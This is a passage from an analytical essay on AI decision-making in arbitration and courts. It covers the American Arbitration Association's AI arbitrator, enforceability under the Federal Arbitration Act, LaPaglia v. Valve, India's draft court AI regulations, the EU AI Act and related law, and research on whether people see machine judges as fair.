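where *p* and *q* are the claimant's and the respondent's estimates of the claimant's chance, *J* is the amount in dispute, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their costs. Here the left side is $20,000 and the right side is $10,000. If a forecast persuaded both firms that the chance was 60 per cent, any settlement between $25,000 and $35,000 would leave both better off than arbitration.

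The formula also suggests that cheaper arbitration could discourage settlement. If the AI arbitrator reduced each firm's costs to $3,000, the range would shrink to between $27,000 and $33,000, because the firms would save less by settling.

However, the simulator may not bring the two firms' estimates closer together. Each firm writes both sides' cases and will probably write its own better. Suttle and Lillis found that AI judges favour the stronger advocate, so both firms might receive a simulated win and become more stubborn. The subcontractor also can't learn from a single simulated decision whether it would win six times out of ten or nine.

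The association says the simulator uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. A firm that expects to use the AI arbitrator could therefore rewrite its arguments until the simulator's decision is in its favour. If the AI arbitrator responds in the same way, the firm that practised more with the simulator would start with a favourable draft.

### Would a court enforce an award that no person made?

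A person signs every award the service issues, so the service does not test whether the law requires a human arbitrator. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards, with a few exceptions. It does not define arbitration or explicitly require an arbitrator to be a person.

The best argument for enforcing a machine's award is that the Federal Arbitration Act is meant to hold parties to their agreement, whatever procedure they chose. But Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement is questionable if no human signs off on the award. The Supreme Court has described arbitration as a process before a neutral third party. The act also lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrators were corrupt or clearly biased, which suggests that its drafters had human arbitrators in mind. This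 is weaker evidence that they would have forbidden machines, since they were writing in 1925 and had no reason to consider them.

If a court decided that a program's output was not an award, ordinary contract law might still bind the parties to it, as it would if they had agreed to set a price by a published index. The winner would have to sue for breach of contract and would lose the act's quicker route to a court judgment.

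Once a court accepts that something is an award, the loser has little chance of overturning it. A court can set an award aside if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded the powers the parties granted, but it generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that one invented citation "would be enough" to overturn an award. A federal judge can withdraw a faulty opinion, as Neals did, but if an arbitrator made the same mistake, the loser might have no remedy.

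Other countries may be stricter. Sinnott, a construction lawyer, notes that Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure requires a human arbitrator. Under the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure differed from what the parties had agreed. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* argues that this ground for refusal will probably apply if AI wrote the essential reasoning. The argument is stronger against an arbitrator who used AI without permission than against the association's service, whose users have agreed to an AI draft.

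### LaPaglia v. Valve

In April 2025 a man named LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award, alleging that the arbitrator, Saydah, had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. LaPaglia had accused Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, of acting as a monopoly. The association handled the case under its ordinary procedure, and Saydah ruled for Valve. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the award came 15 days after the final written arguments, over the winter holidays. LaPaglia alleged that Saydah had spoken of using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanted to finish the case before a trip.

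LaPaglia's best evidence was in the award itself, which stated that the gaming platform Roblox was succeeding with "more mature content like horror elements" and described a cloud partnership between Sony and Microsoft. LaPaglia said neither side had offered evidence of these things. An arbitrator who relies on facts outside the record gives the parties no chance to answer them, even if the facts are true. But a person who follows the games industry could have added these details from memory, so they do not prove that AI wrote the award.

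His other evidence was much weaker. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a person or AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had, but chatbots can't reliably tell. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for citing cases that AI had invented. It added that the new petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia decision that did not contain it.

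The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case on 9 December because it did not involve more than $75,000, as a federal lawsuit of this kind must. The monopoly claim in the underlying dispute did not give the court jurisdiction, because under *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022) a federal court asked to set aside an award must base its jurisdiction on the request itself. The judge did not decide whether Saydah had used AI or whether it would have mattered.

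LaPaglia argued that his contract promised "a neutral arbitrator", and that courts already set aside awards when an arbitrator hands the decision to another person. Another court will probably have to consider a similar argument soon, because a Massachusetts kindergarten teacher is suing to redo the arbitration over her firing (Manganis, 2026, *Fired Teacher Says AI Tainted Review And Arbitration*). She had claimed that her principal used AI to write her final evaluation, and she now says the arbitrator used AI to assess that claim. A Canadian ruling has already set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes the ruling as apparently novel and asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious errors.

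### Two builders and a phone customer

The association's main answer to these worries is that its customers choose the service. Mayer Brown (2025) quotes an association representative who told a webinar that "no one can force you to do it". This is a good answer for two construction firms that have lawyers and are already in a dispute. They know what they are arguing about and what a mistake would cost, and they can decide that a cheaper procedure is worth the risk. They have more freedom than a criminal defendant, who can waive a jury but cannot choose an AI instead.

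Consent is less convincing when one side writes the contract. Quinn Emanuel notes that the parties can agree to the AI arbitrator before any dispute exists. A large contractor could put a clause to that effect in every subcontract, and a small electrical firm that needed the work would probably sign.

Consumers have even less choice. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause against customers who were charged $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. They had accepted the company's standard terms and could not sue as a group with other customers. The association expects its AI arbitrator to expand into consumer and employment cases. If it accepts advance consent in those cases too, a customer who clicks to accept terms she has not read could count as having opted in.

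The association could avoid most of this problem by requiring consent from consumers and employees after the dispute has begun. States may have less power to impose such limits. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state laws that interfere with arbitration's basic features.

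### Pasquale's case against trading procedural rights

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale thinks people should not be able to trade away some rights, even if they understand the bargain. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, Pasquale (2021) lists four such rights: to explain one's case, to have a human decide it, to receive an explanation and to appeal. He would guarantee them in all but the most trivial or routine disputes between people and governments.

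He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software search their social media for signs that they can work. The software could then stop their benefits, and they could not appeal. Someone who needs money for food may take the $20 without thinking much about a decision that might come years later. She also cannot judge the risk if the state keeps secret how the software works.

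Her choice also affects other people. Once most claimants have accepted, officials may wonder what the rest are hiding. The right to a human decision would still exist, but using it would look suspicious. Pasquale compares this to job applicants who list their university grades. When enough of them do, employers assume that anyone who leaves the grades out did badly, and soon nearly everybody has to list them.

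Pasquale also draws on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way. A judge who sends someone to prison could, in principle, go to prison herself, but software could not. This argument is strong for decisions about prison and benefits but weaker for a dispute between two companies over wiring.

His argument applies less directly to arbitration, because constitutional due process limits governments and generally does not govern private contracts, and parties to ordinary arbitration already give up most of their right to appeal. But he criticises employers for moving workers' claims from court to arbitration with fewer protections. His point about suspicion could also apply to builders if contractors came to assume that a subcontractor who refused the AI arbitrator had a weak claim.

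### When the alternative is no hearing

Supporters of AI arbitration answer that many people with small claims never get a human decision anyway. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) suggests that the service could help with disputes that would otherwise cost too much to arbitrate. Suppose the subcontractor is owed $6,000 and has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so its claim is worth $4,200 on average. If ordinary arbitration costs $5,000, it will give up, and a right to a purely human decision is of little use to it. If the AI arbitrator cuts the cost by 40 per cent, to $3,000, the claim becomes worth bringing.

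This is a serious objection to an outright ban, but it does not apply to the smallest claims. At the current fee, a customer disputing $30.22 would pay about 83 times that amount just to file. Many American states also have small claims courts, where people can bring disputes over several thousand dollars cheaply and without a lawyer. Someone with access to one could take the dispute to a human judge instead of the AI arbitrator.

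The reply is also less persuasive when the side offering the bargain controls the alternative. Pasquale notes that long delays in disability cases could make a quick automated decision look humane, even though the government is responsible for the delays. A company that writes the arbitration clause could likewise make the human procedure slow or expensive, then offer customers the AI arbitrator as a favour. Gorer expects that large disputes may keep human arbitrators while small ones go to AI. If so, the people who most need cheap arbitration would be the least able to refuse an AI arbitrator.

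## India's draft court regulations and other laws that reserve decisions for judges

Two building firms can choose whether to use an AI arbitrator, but people in court usually have no say in what software the judge uses, so they depend on the court's own rules. In June 2026 a committee of India's Supreme Court proposed an unusually detailed set of rules, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). The draft would leave findings of fact to judges and ban risk scores, but it would also direct courts to look actively for ways to use AI.

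### A draft, not yet a rule

Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* reports that Justice P.S. Narasimha headed the committee. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* describes an earlier case in which an Indian trial court relied on precedents that AI had invented. The Supreme Court called this "misconduct" and refused to treat it as an ordinary mistake.

The committee asked for comments by 20 June, and the Supreme Court of India later extended the deadline to 15 July. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that an association of lawyers who file cases in the Supreme Court urged caution. The court had apparently not adopted the regulations by 1 October, when Chief Justice Surya Kant still called them "Draft Regulations", according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But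 Can Never Replace Judges* (2026).

If adopted, the regulations could take effect at different times in different courts. The Chief Justice of India would set the starting date for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would set it for that court and the courts and tribunals below it. Different provisions could also start on different dates. A defendant in one state might therefore be protected from risk scores a year before a defendant in another.

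### Who decides the facts

Regulation 4 gives judicial officers the exclusive "ultimate authority to determine matters of law, fact and justice". India has almost no jury trials, so judges normally find the facts. Because the regulation covers facts as well as law, a court could not let software decide that a tenant stopped paying in March and leave only the legal consequences to the judge. Regulation 8 makes judges who use AI solely accountable for their decisions, so they could not excuse an obviously wrong ruling by saying that the software had invented something.

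Regulation 19 lists uses of AI that a court may approve, including scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and document summaries. Each needs written approval and an officer to supervise it. Summaries come closest to fact-finding. If a summary of a long cross-examination leaves out the witness's key admission that the street was dark, the judge may never learn of it, despite keeping full authority to decide the facts.

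The draft's list of permitted AI uses does not include drafting judgments. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* reports that the draft permits AI for "drafting", but the only documents listed for drafting are standard forms, notices, summons and other administrative documents. Since the list is illustrative, a court could still approve a tool that writes judgments. The High Court of Kerala already prohibits using generative AI to write judgments, according to Mondaq. The draft requires courts to give written reasons for restricting an AI tool, so the Kerala court might have to justify its ban.

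### What Regulation 20 prohibits

Regulation 20 contains prohibitions that no chief justice could relax. Four of them bear directly on how a judge reaches a decision:

- A court may not reach an outcome, including a finding of fact, by algorithm alone.
- It may not use AI to score people's risk of fleeing or reoffending, their eligibility for bail, or their credibility.
- It may not use AI to predict or profile the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers.
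- It may not use an opaque system where this may materially affect someone's rights or liberty.

The ban on risk scores goes much further than *State v. Loomis*, which let Wisconsin judges consider a score if they remained free to reject it. An Indian judge deciding on bail would still have to predict whether the accused will return to court, but without a score. This could make bail decisions better or worse, because judges in the bail studies varied widely in how well they did compared with an algorithm. A simple points checklist might fall outside the ban, because the draft defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" outputs from data.

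The draft defines risk scoring inconsistently. It describes it as estimating the probability of someone's *future* behaviour, but gives as an example the credibility of witnesses, which concerns whether an account of the past is true. A court would probably read the ban on risk scoring to cover a program that rates Daniel Reed's sister "low credibility" when she gives him an alibi. The ban less clearly covers a program that lists five places where her testimony conflicts with her phone records. That list looks like a document summary, which courts may approve, but it could affect the judge's view of her just as much as the rating.

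The ban on predicting conduct may cover tools already in use. Mondaq reports that the High Court of Gujarat uses AI to help direct cases to mediation or other forms of settlement. If the software estimates which parties are likely to settle, it is predicting their conduct. Courts would have a year after the regulations took effect to review existing systems.

The ban on opaque systems could be the broadest of the four. A system counts as explainable only if it can give an account of its reasoning, factors and weightings that a litigant can understand without technical training. A language model can produce such an account on request, but the account may be false. The ban will exclude very little if courts accept any plausible account. If they require a true one, they could not use language models for research or summaries in most contested cases, even though Regulation 19 lists both uses.

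The draft is less strict about AI output that a party offers as evidence. Regulation 20 requires the party to disclose that AI produced it. The proposed American Rule 707 would instead have required proof that the system was reliable. India would set up an authority to verify content from generative AI, but the standards have not been written yet.

### Are forecasts of the outcome barred?

Bar and Bench correctly reported that the draft bars AI from "predicting bail outcomes". The ban comes from a proviso in Regulation 16, which mostly encourages courts to adopt AI. The proviso prohibits using tools that assist in court processes for "dispute-outcome prediction". Regulation 20 bars estimates of what the accused will do, but does not mention estimates of what the judge will decide.

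A chief justice may relax most of the regulations for a particular court or system, though not Regulation 20. Regulation 16, the ban on forecasts, is not expressly protected in this way, but it is one of the general principles in the draft's second chapter, which a relaxation may not violate. A chief justice who wanted to allow forecasts would therefore have a weak case.

The remedies differ more clearly. The draft creates a special complaint procedure only for harm from uses that Regulation 20 prohibits, so a litigant whose judge had looked at a forecast would have to rely on an appeal or another ordinary remedy.

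The ban also covers only the courts' own work. A lawyer could still buy a forecast before advising a client to settle, and the draft would not stop a researcher from comparing named judges, which France's Article 33 makes a crime.

### How much work "alone" does

Regulation 20 of India's draft court regulations forbids reaching judicial outcomes "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI-generated material. This is narrower than The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) suggests when it reports that the regulation strictly forbids using AI to reach judicial outcomes. A judge who reads an AI draft, corrects a date and signs it could argue that the result did not come from the algorithm alone.

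The draft adds to the uncertainty by defining algorithmic decision-making as the use of an algorithm's output, "in whole or in part", to inform, recommend or arrive at a decision. The term therefore covers both a judge who glances at a summary and a program that issues judgments automatically. Because the term is so broad, a judge cannot tell from the added word "alone" how much thinking of her own is enough.

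Other parts of Regulation 20 require the judge to be the "determinative authority" and to treat any AI output on the verdict or sentence as advice that needs "independent judicial evaluation". Together, these provisions should prevent a judge from quickly signing off on the AI's output. But Regulation 8 lets the responsible officer skip checking an AI output if she records her reasons. That exception probably cannot apply to a suggested verdict, because nobody may relax Regulation 20. It could apply to the summary of evidence on which the judge bases her verdict.

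It would also be hard to prove that a judge had not really evaluated the output. The draft requires courts to keep a register of approved systems and a database of incidents, but not a record of how often judges reject a system's suggestions.

### Telling the parties

Under Regulation 43, a court must inform the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" with case management, document analysis or judicial administration that may affect their case. The draft does not define "materially". A summary of forty witness statements would surely count, but a search that found two of the twenty precedents cited in a judgment might not, even if the outcome depended on one of them.

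*Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts*, an Indian Express explainer by researchers at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, concludes that litigants would not learn of every use of AI. However, another sentence in the same regulation requires courts to declare any AI use on a standard form, with no mention of materiality. It does not specify who receives the form. The explainer's conclusion is right if the form stays in the court's files, but parties who received it would learn of almost every use.

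Lawyers would face a stricter disclosure duty than judges. They would have to certify any AI use in preparing a document, even if software only tidied one paragraph, while a judge might use AI the same way in a ruling without telling them. Courts have good reason to be strict with lawyers, who have filed many invented citations, but a false citation does more harm in a judgment than in a brief. The complaint procedure also depends on disclosure, because a party who never learns that the judge used AI can hardly complain about it.

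### A presumption in favour of AI

Regulation 16 requires every court to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI that demonstrably improves access to justice, reduces delay or makes administration more efficient. The presumption favours responsible adoption unless someone proves otherwise. Regulation 17 is headed "Innovation over Restraint".

Supporters can point to India's large court backlogs. Mondaq reports more than 93,000 pending matters as of March 2026, apparently counting only the Supreme Court. Caution about a scheduling tool can also harm a prisoner who has been waiting years for a hearing.

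The draft is unclear about who must prove whether a tool works. "Demonstrably" suggests that the tool's supporters must show that it does, while "unless proved otherwise" puts the burden on its opponents. Ben Green, the critic of human oversight rules, would always put the burden on the agency that wants the software. The draft partly meets his demand by requiring a technical and ethical assessment before approval and audits at least once a year. But courts must conduct the audits in-house and may not share the code or data with outside auditors, so the public would mostly have to trust the courts' own account.

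The draft also allows trial runs in an isolated test environment, but courts may not use the results in any real decision. This protects litigants from an untested tool. It also means that a court can use these runs to measure how often a summary is wrong, but not how often a busy judge would notice the errors. Measuring that would require a trial with judges deciding real cases, which a court could run under the draft only after approving the tool.

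### Europe treats the AI judge's assistant as a product

The EU's AI Act allows most uses of AI in court but imposes duties on those who supply and use the software. Its Annex III, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to assist judges "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying that law to a case. Similar tools for arbitration and mediation are also high-risk, so a European version of the American Arbitration Association's service would probably be covered.

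Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that a person can understand and override them. Courts that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them. The Act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" raises the same difficulty as "alone" in India's draft regulations.

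The Act's best-known statement about judges, in Recital 61, is that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and guides how courts read it, but does not create a binding duty by itself. No article expressly bans an AI judge. The Act's oversight duties would make a fully automatic judge hard to defend, but a firm prohibition has to come from other law, such as a national constitution or data protection law.

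The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a tool that drafts judgments as high-risk, even if it only handles small claims. A tool that transcribes hearings is not high-risk. Neither is one that builds a chronology from the evidence, because the Commission regards this as organising the facts without evaluating them. That is doubtful, since including Reed's phone call at 9:30 in a chronology of a robbery but omitting his sister's at 9:35 involves a judgment about which facts matter.

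When the tool is used can also matter. The Commission would exempt a program that checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions she has missed, provided it doesn't suggest the answers or assess credibility. It reasons that the human work is already complete. But a judge who learns that she has overlooked an alibi may, and ideally should, change her mind.

These duties were to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for judicial AI. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but suppliers and public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that starts using a drafting tool in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

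Under Article 74.8, data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies supervise these systems. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies. Companies that sell the software therefore face a much greater risk of fines than judges who rely on it too heavily.

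### Italy, Colombia and UNESCO

When courts use AI, Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. The law does not use the word "alone", so an Italian judge who let a program decide which of two witnesses to believe would break this rule even if she wrote the rest of the judgment herself. The rule is clearer than India's, but it includes no duty to tell the parties about AI and no penalty of its own.

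Italy's justice ministry authorises the use of AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act is fully implemented, and the EU's delay in implementing it will probably prolong that power. India's draft regulations would leave approval to committees of judges. This better protects judicial independence, because a government that chooses the judges' software can influence what they read.

In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic boy's treatment. He asked ChatGPT whether autistic children were exempt from such fees, and included its answers in his ruling in the boy's favour. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision on other legal grounds before consulting ChatGPT.

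The court held that AI may not replace a judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding. It called on judges to be open about using AI and to check its answers, and ordered the council that runs the judiciary to issue guidance, which it did in December 2024. The court's distinction between using AI before and after deciding resembles the European Commission's. Usually only the judge knows which came first, so the distinction is hard to verify, as was the judge's statement in *Loomis* that the score had made no difference.

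UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, published in December 2025, set out 15 principles, including human oversight, transparency and the ability to contest decisions. They treat AI as an aid to judges. They are not binding, but a country with no rules on AI in courts could adopt them more easily than India's 57 regulations.

| | Forbids | Permits | Enforcement |
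|---|---|---|---|
| India (draft) | Outcomes by algorithm alone, risk and credibility scores, forecasts in court work | Approved research, summaries, transcription, translation and administration | Suspension of the system, and complaints to the court that used it |
| EU AI Act | Predicting crime from profiling alone, but no express ban on an AI judge | Judicial AI that meets the high-risk duties | Regulators and fines, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
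| Italy | Leaving the law, facts, evidence or ruling to AI | Uses that the justice ministry regulates or authorises | No specific penalty, so mainly appeals |
| Colombia | Replacing the judge in weighing evidence, reasoning or deciding | Support that the judge discloses and checks | Constitutional claims for breach of due process |
| UNESCO | Nothing binding | Assistance under human oversight | None |

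### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has considered the word "solely", which is close in meaning to "alone". Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her roughly how its scoring worked but kept the weight of each factor secret.

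SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the borrower would have had no effective protection, because only SCHUFA knew how the score worked and the lender would have counted as the decision-maker.

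Similarly, in *Loomis*, the judge could not explain the company's formula, and the company refused to. If a court applied the SCHUFA reasoning to judges, a signature would not be enough to make the decision human, and the court would have to ask how strongly the judge had relied on the software. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind Indian courts, and a separate EU directive covers automated decisions in criminal cases, but an Indian judge could use the same reasoning to interpret "alone".

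The test is difficult to apply because a judge can agree with a system without relying on it. The Dane County judge agreed with the formula in 76 per cent of cases after seeing its recommendation, but would have agreed in about 70 per cent anyway. To find out whether its judges were drawing strongly on a system, a court would need a comparison group of cases decided without it. SCHUFA's lenders had no such group.

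### Does human rights law require a human judge?

A country could repeal any of these rules, so some lawyers look for a firmer basis in human rights treaties. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds India, Italy and Colombia, also requires the tribunal to be competent. Neither treaty says that the tribunal's members must be human.

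The argument that judges must be human relies on how courts have interpreted the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes both technical ability and moral integrity. It is hard to see how a program, however accurate, could have moral integrity. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, likewise explains independence in terms of how judges are appointed and how secure they are in office.

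Another line of cases concerns fact-finding. In *Dan v. Moldova* (2011), a trial court acquitted a head teacher of taking a bribe, but an appeal court convicted him on the written record. The European Court found the trial unfair, reasoning that those who decide guilt should in principle hear the witnesses in person and assess whether they can be trusted. An AI judge working from a transcript would have the same limitation, though one that received live video and sound might not.

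Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, examined AI in a 2025 report to the General Assembly and argued that the right to a fair trial should guarantee access to a human judge. A special rapporteur's reports carry weight in interpreting human rights treaties but do not bind governments.

Opponents can answer that the treaties' silence proves little either way, because the drafters, working in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, assumed that judges were human and had no reason to choose between people and machines. The European Court also defines a tribunal largely by its function. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), it described a body that decides matters within its competence by applying rules of law after a set procedure, which software might one day do. But the same judgment lists the members' terms of office among the things that make a tribunal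 independent, and a term of office makes little sense for a program.

Even if the treaties require a human judge, they may not require one at the first stage. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court accepted that officials may punish minor offences, such as careless driving, if the accused can take the case to a proper court. By the same reasoning, a state might let software decide speeding fines or small debts, as long as a human judge could hear the whole case again. The protection would then depend on people asking for that hearing, and someone who owes €80 may well not ask if going to court means losing a day's pay.

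## What the cases share and whether they justify a human decision-maker

If people have to ask for a human judge to get one, they need to know whether it is worth asking. The nine cases below show where courts and companies already keep a person in charge and what the people affected can do about a machine's mistakes.

| Case | What the AI does | Who has the last word | Did the parties agree to it? | Can they contest the output? | What is at stake |
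|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sullivan v. Louisiana* | Nothing, but the ruling would also cover software that forecasts verdicts | The jury | No | Yes, on appeal | A murder conviction |
| *People v. Collins* and Rule 707 | Supplies evidence (in *Collins*, a person did the sum) | The jury or trial judge | No | Yes, but cross-examination works poorly on software | Liberty or money |
| *State v. Loomis* | Scores an offender's risk | The sentencing judge | No | The answers behind the score, but not the formula | Years in prison |
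| France's Article 33 | Forecasts decisions from judges' names | The court | No | Seldom, because forecasts stay outside court | Pressure on judges and the choice of court |
| Chapel Hill mock trial | Gives a verdict | The AI jurors | No real parties | No | Nothing |
| Chicago experiments | Answers a legal question | Nobody, since no ruling took effect | No real parties | No | Nothing |
| Wisconsin and Pakistan trials | Recommends bail terms, or answers judges' questions | The judge | No | Mostly by challenging the judge's decision | Jail before trial, and many kinds of dispute |
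| American Arbitration Association | Drafts the award | The arbitrator | Yes | The summaries, but not the draft | Money |
| India's draft regulations | Researches and summarises | The judge | No | Yes, if they learn of it | Every kind of dispute |

Software made the final decision only in the Chapel Hill mock trial, where nobody could go to prison. Real people affected by a system's output could often challenge the information that went into it, but not how it reached its answer. Loomis could correct his list of arrests, and the two building firms can correct the summary of an email. The firms are also the only parties that agreed to the use of AI, and they risk only money.

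### Advice or decision, fact or law

The cases differ most in whether the AI advises a decision-maker or replaces one. Arguments about mistakes apply to both, because a judge who trusts a wrong summary can reach the same wrong result as an AI that decides alone. Arguments about who ought to judge apply only when the AI replaces the judge, so they are no objection to a judge who reads a risk score and then makes up her own mind, even if the score is useless.

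Appeal judges defer to findings of fact, so an AI's mistake about the facts would be harder to correct than a mistake about the law. AI has done best on legal questions, such as the one GPT-5 answered perfectly in Chicago. None of the nine cases tested whether a model can tell which of two witnesses is right.

### Accuracy and Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines four justifications for such a right: that human decision-makers might make fewer mistakes, that people should take part in decisions about them, that the state should act on reasons that concern the individual, and that machine decisions cause wider social harm. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects all four as general grounds for a right.

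He argues that when people and algorithms can do the same task, the algorithm usually makes fewer mistakes. One study he cites estimated that an algorithm could cut the share of defendants who reoffended after being released at a first hearing for domestic violence from 20 to 10 per cent.

Huq also warns that human corrections can make results worse. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Huq treats the guidelines as a very simple algorithm and points out that differences between judges' sentences grew sharply after the ruling, almost doubling in some places. Larger differences do not prove that judges made more mistakes, though, since the guidelines might have been consistently too harsh.

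Catherine Taylor's story is harder for Huq to answer. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and cost her federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to human review would also attract people whom the machine had correctly refused, and that a reviewer could not reliably tell them from Taylor. People with money and education would probably use the right most. He would rather fix the system for everyone, through a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual performance standards.

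This is a serious argument about welfare and bail, but it is much weaker for trials. Huq limits it to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which they have plenty of past data. He excludes many civil and criminal trials, thinks the right to a jury probably bars machine findings of guilt, and would not give machines decisions with a moral element. His alternative also depends on outcomes that somebody can check, and courts can rarely check whether a defendant was in fact guilty.

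Huq does consider findings about the past. He accepts that penalties based on population statistics alone will not deter anyone, but says the individual has no complaint because deterrence is the state's interest. Yet the spectator who paid to enter the rodeo and still lost in court has a complaint of his own, because nothing he did could have protected him.

### Being heard by a machine

Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested the closely related question of whether people think a machine's procedure is less fair than a human's.

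In one study, Americans read about a man named John Smith who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail, or a short sentence for manslaughter, depending on the story. He always lost. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John could speak at a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent. Each participant read one version and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second, larger study used only the bail story.

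| Average change in the fairness rating | First study (1,710 people) | Second study (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The gap in ratings between the human judge and the algorithm was about as large in the camera dispute as in the manslaughter case, even though sentencing calls for moral judgment. A hearing also raised the algorithm's ratings, and the study found no clear sign that it raised the human judge's ratings more.

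In the second study, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised scores by about as much as having a human judge did, so an algorithm with both would score about the same as a human judge with neither. This supports using AI where people now get an unexplained decision without a hearing. It gives little support for replacing trials, because a human judge with both would still score higher.

The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and whether John felt he had a voice for only 2 per cent. If these estimates are right, the gap should shrink as people come to trust the machines. But the estimates depend on an assumption that the researchers say nobody can verify, and they leave about 30 per cent of the gap unexplained.

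Participants were also reading about a stranger, and the studies took place in 2020 and 2021, before most of them could have used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Real litigants today might react differently. Perceived fairness is an unreliable guide to actual fairness. Earlier research found that people rate a procedure as fairer when they can speak, even if their words have little influence on the result. A government could exploit this by adding a hearing that had no effect on the decision.

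Huq points out that some people may prefer not to face a human. A welfare claimant might find it less humiliating to explain her finances to software than to an official who may dislike her. This supports letting claimants choose, but not taking the official away from those who want one.

### Judges who could be judged

Pasquale's point that people who judge others should be open to the same judgment comes from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They wanted an argument for human judgment that would hold even if machines made no mistakes. They suggest that courts will be ready for robot jurors when there are also robot defendants.

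This argument explains why an accurate forecast of a jury's verdict would be a poor substitute for the jury. But in practice, people who judge are often unlikely to find themselves in the position of those they judge. American immigration judges must be citizens, so they can never face the deportations they order. A federal judge is very unlikely to stand trial for robbing a corner shop. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that this is a reason to use more juries. Even so, courts already accept judgment without role-reversal in some very serious matters, so it cannot be an absolute requirement.

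It fits criminal trials best, because there the state punishes someone in the name of all its citizens, and jurors come from among them.

### Responsibility and mercy

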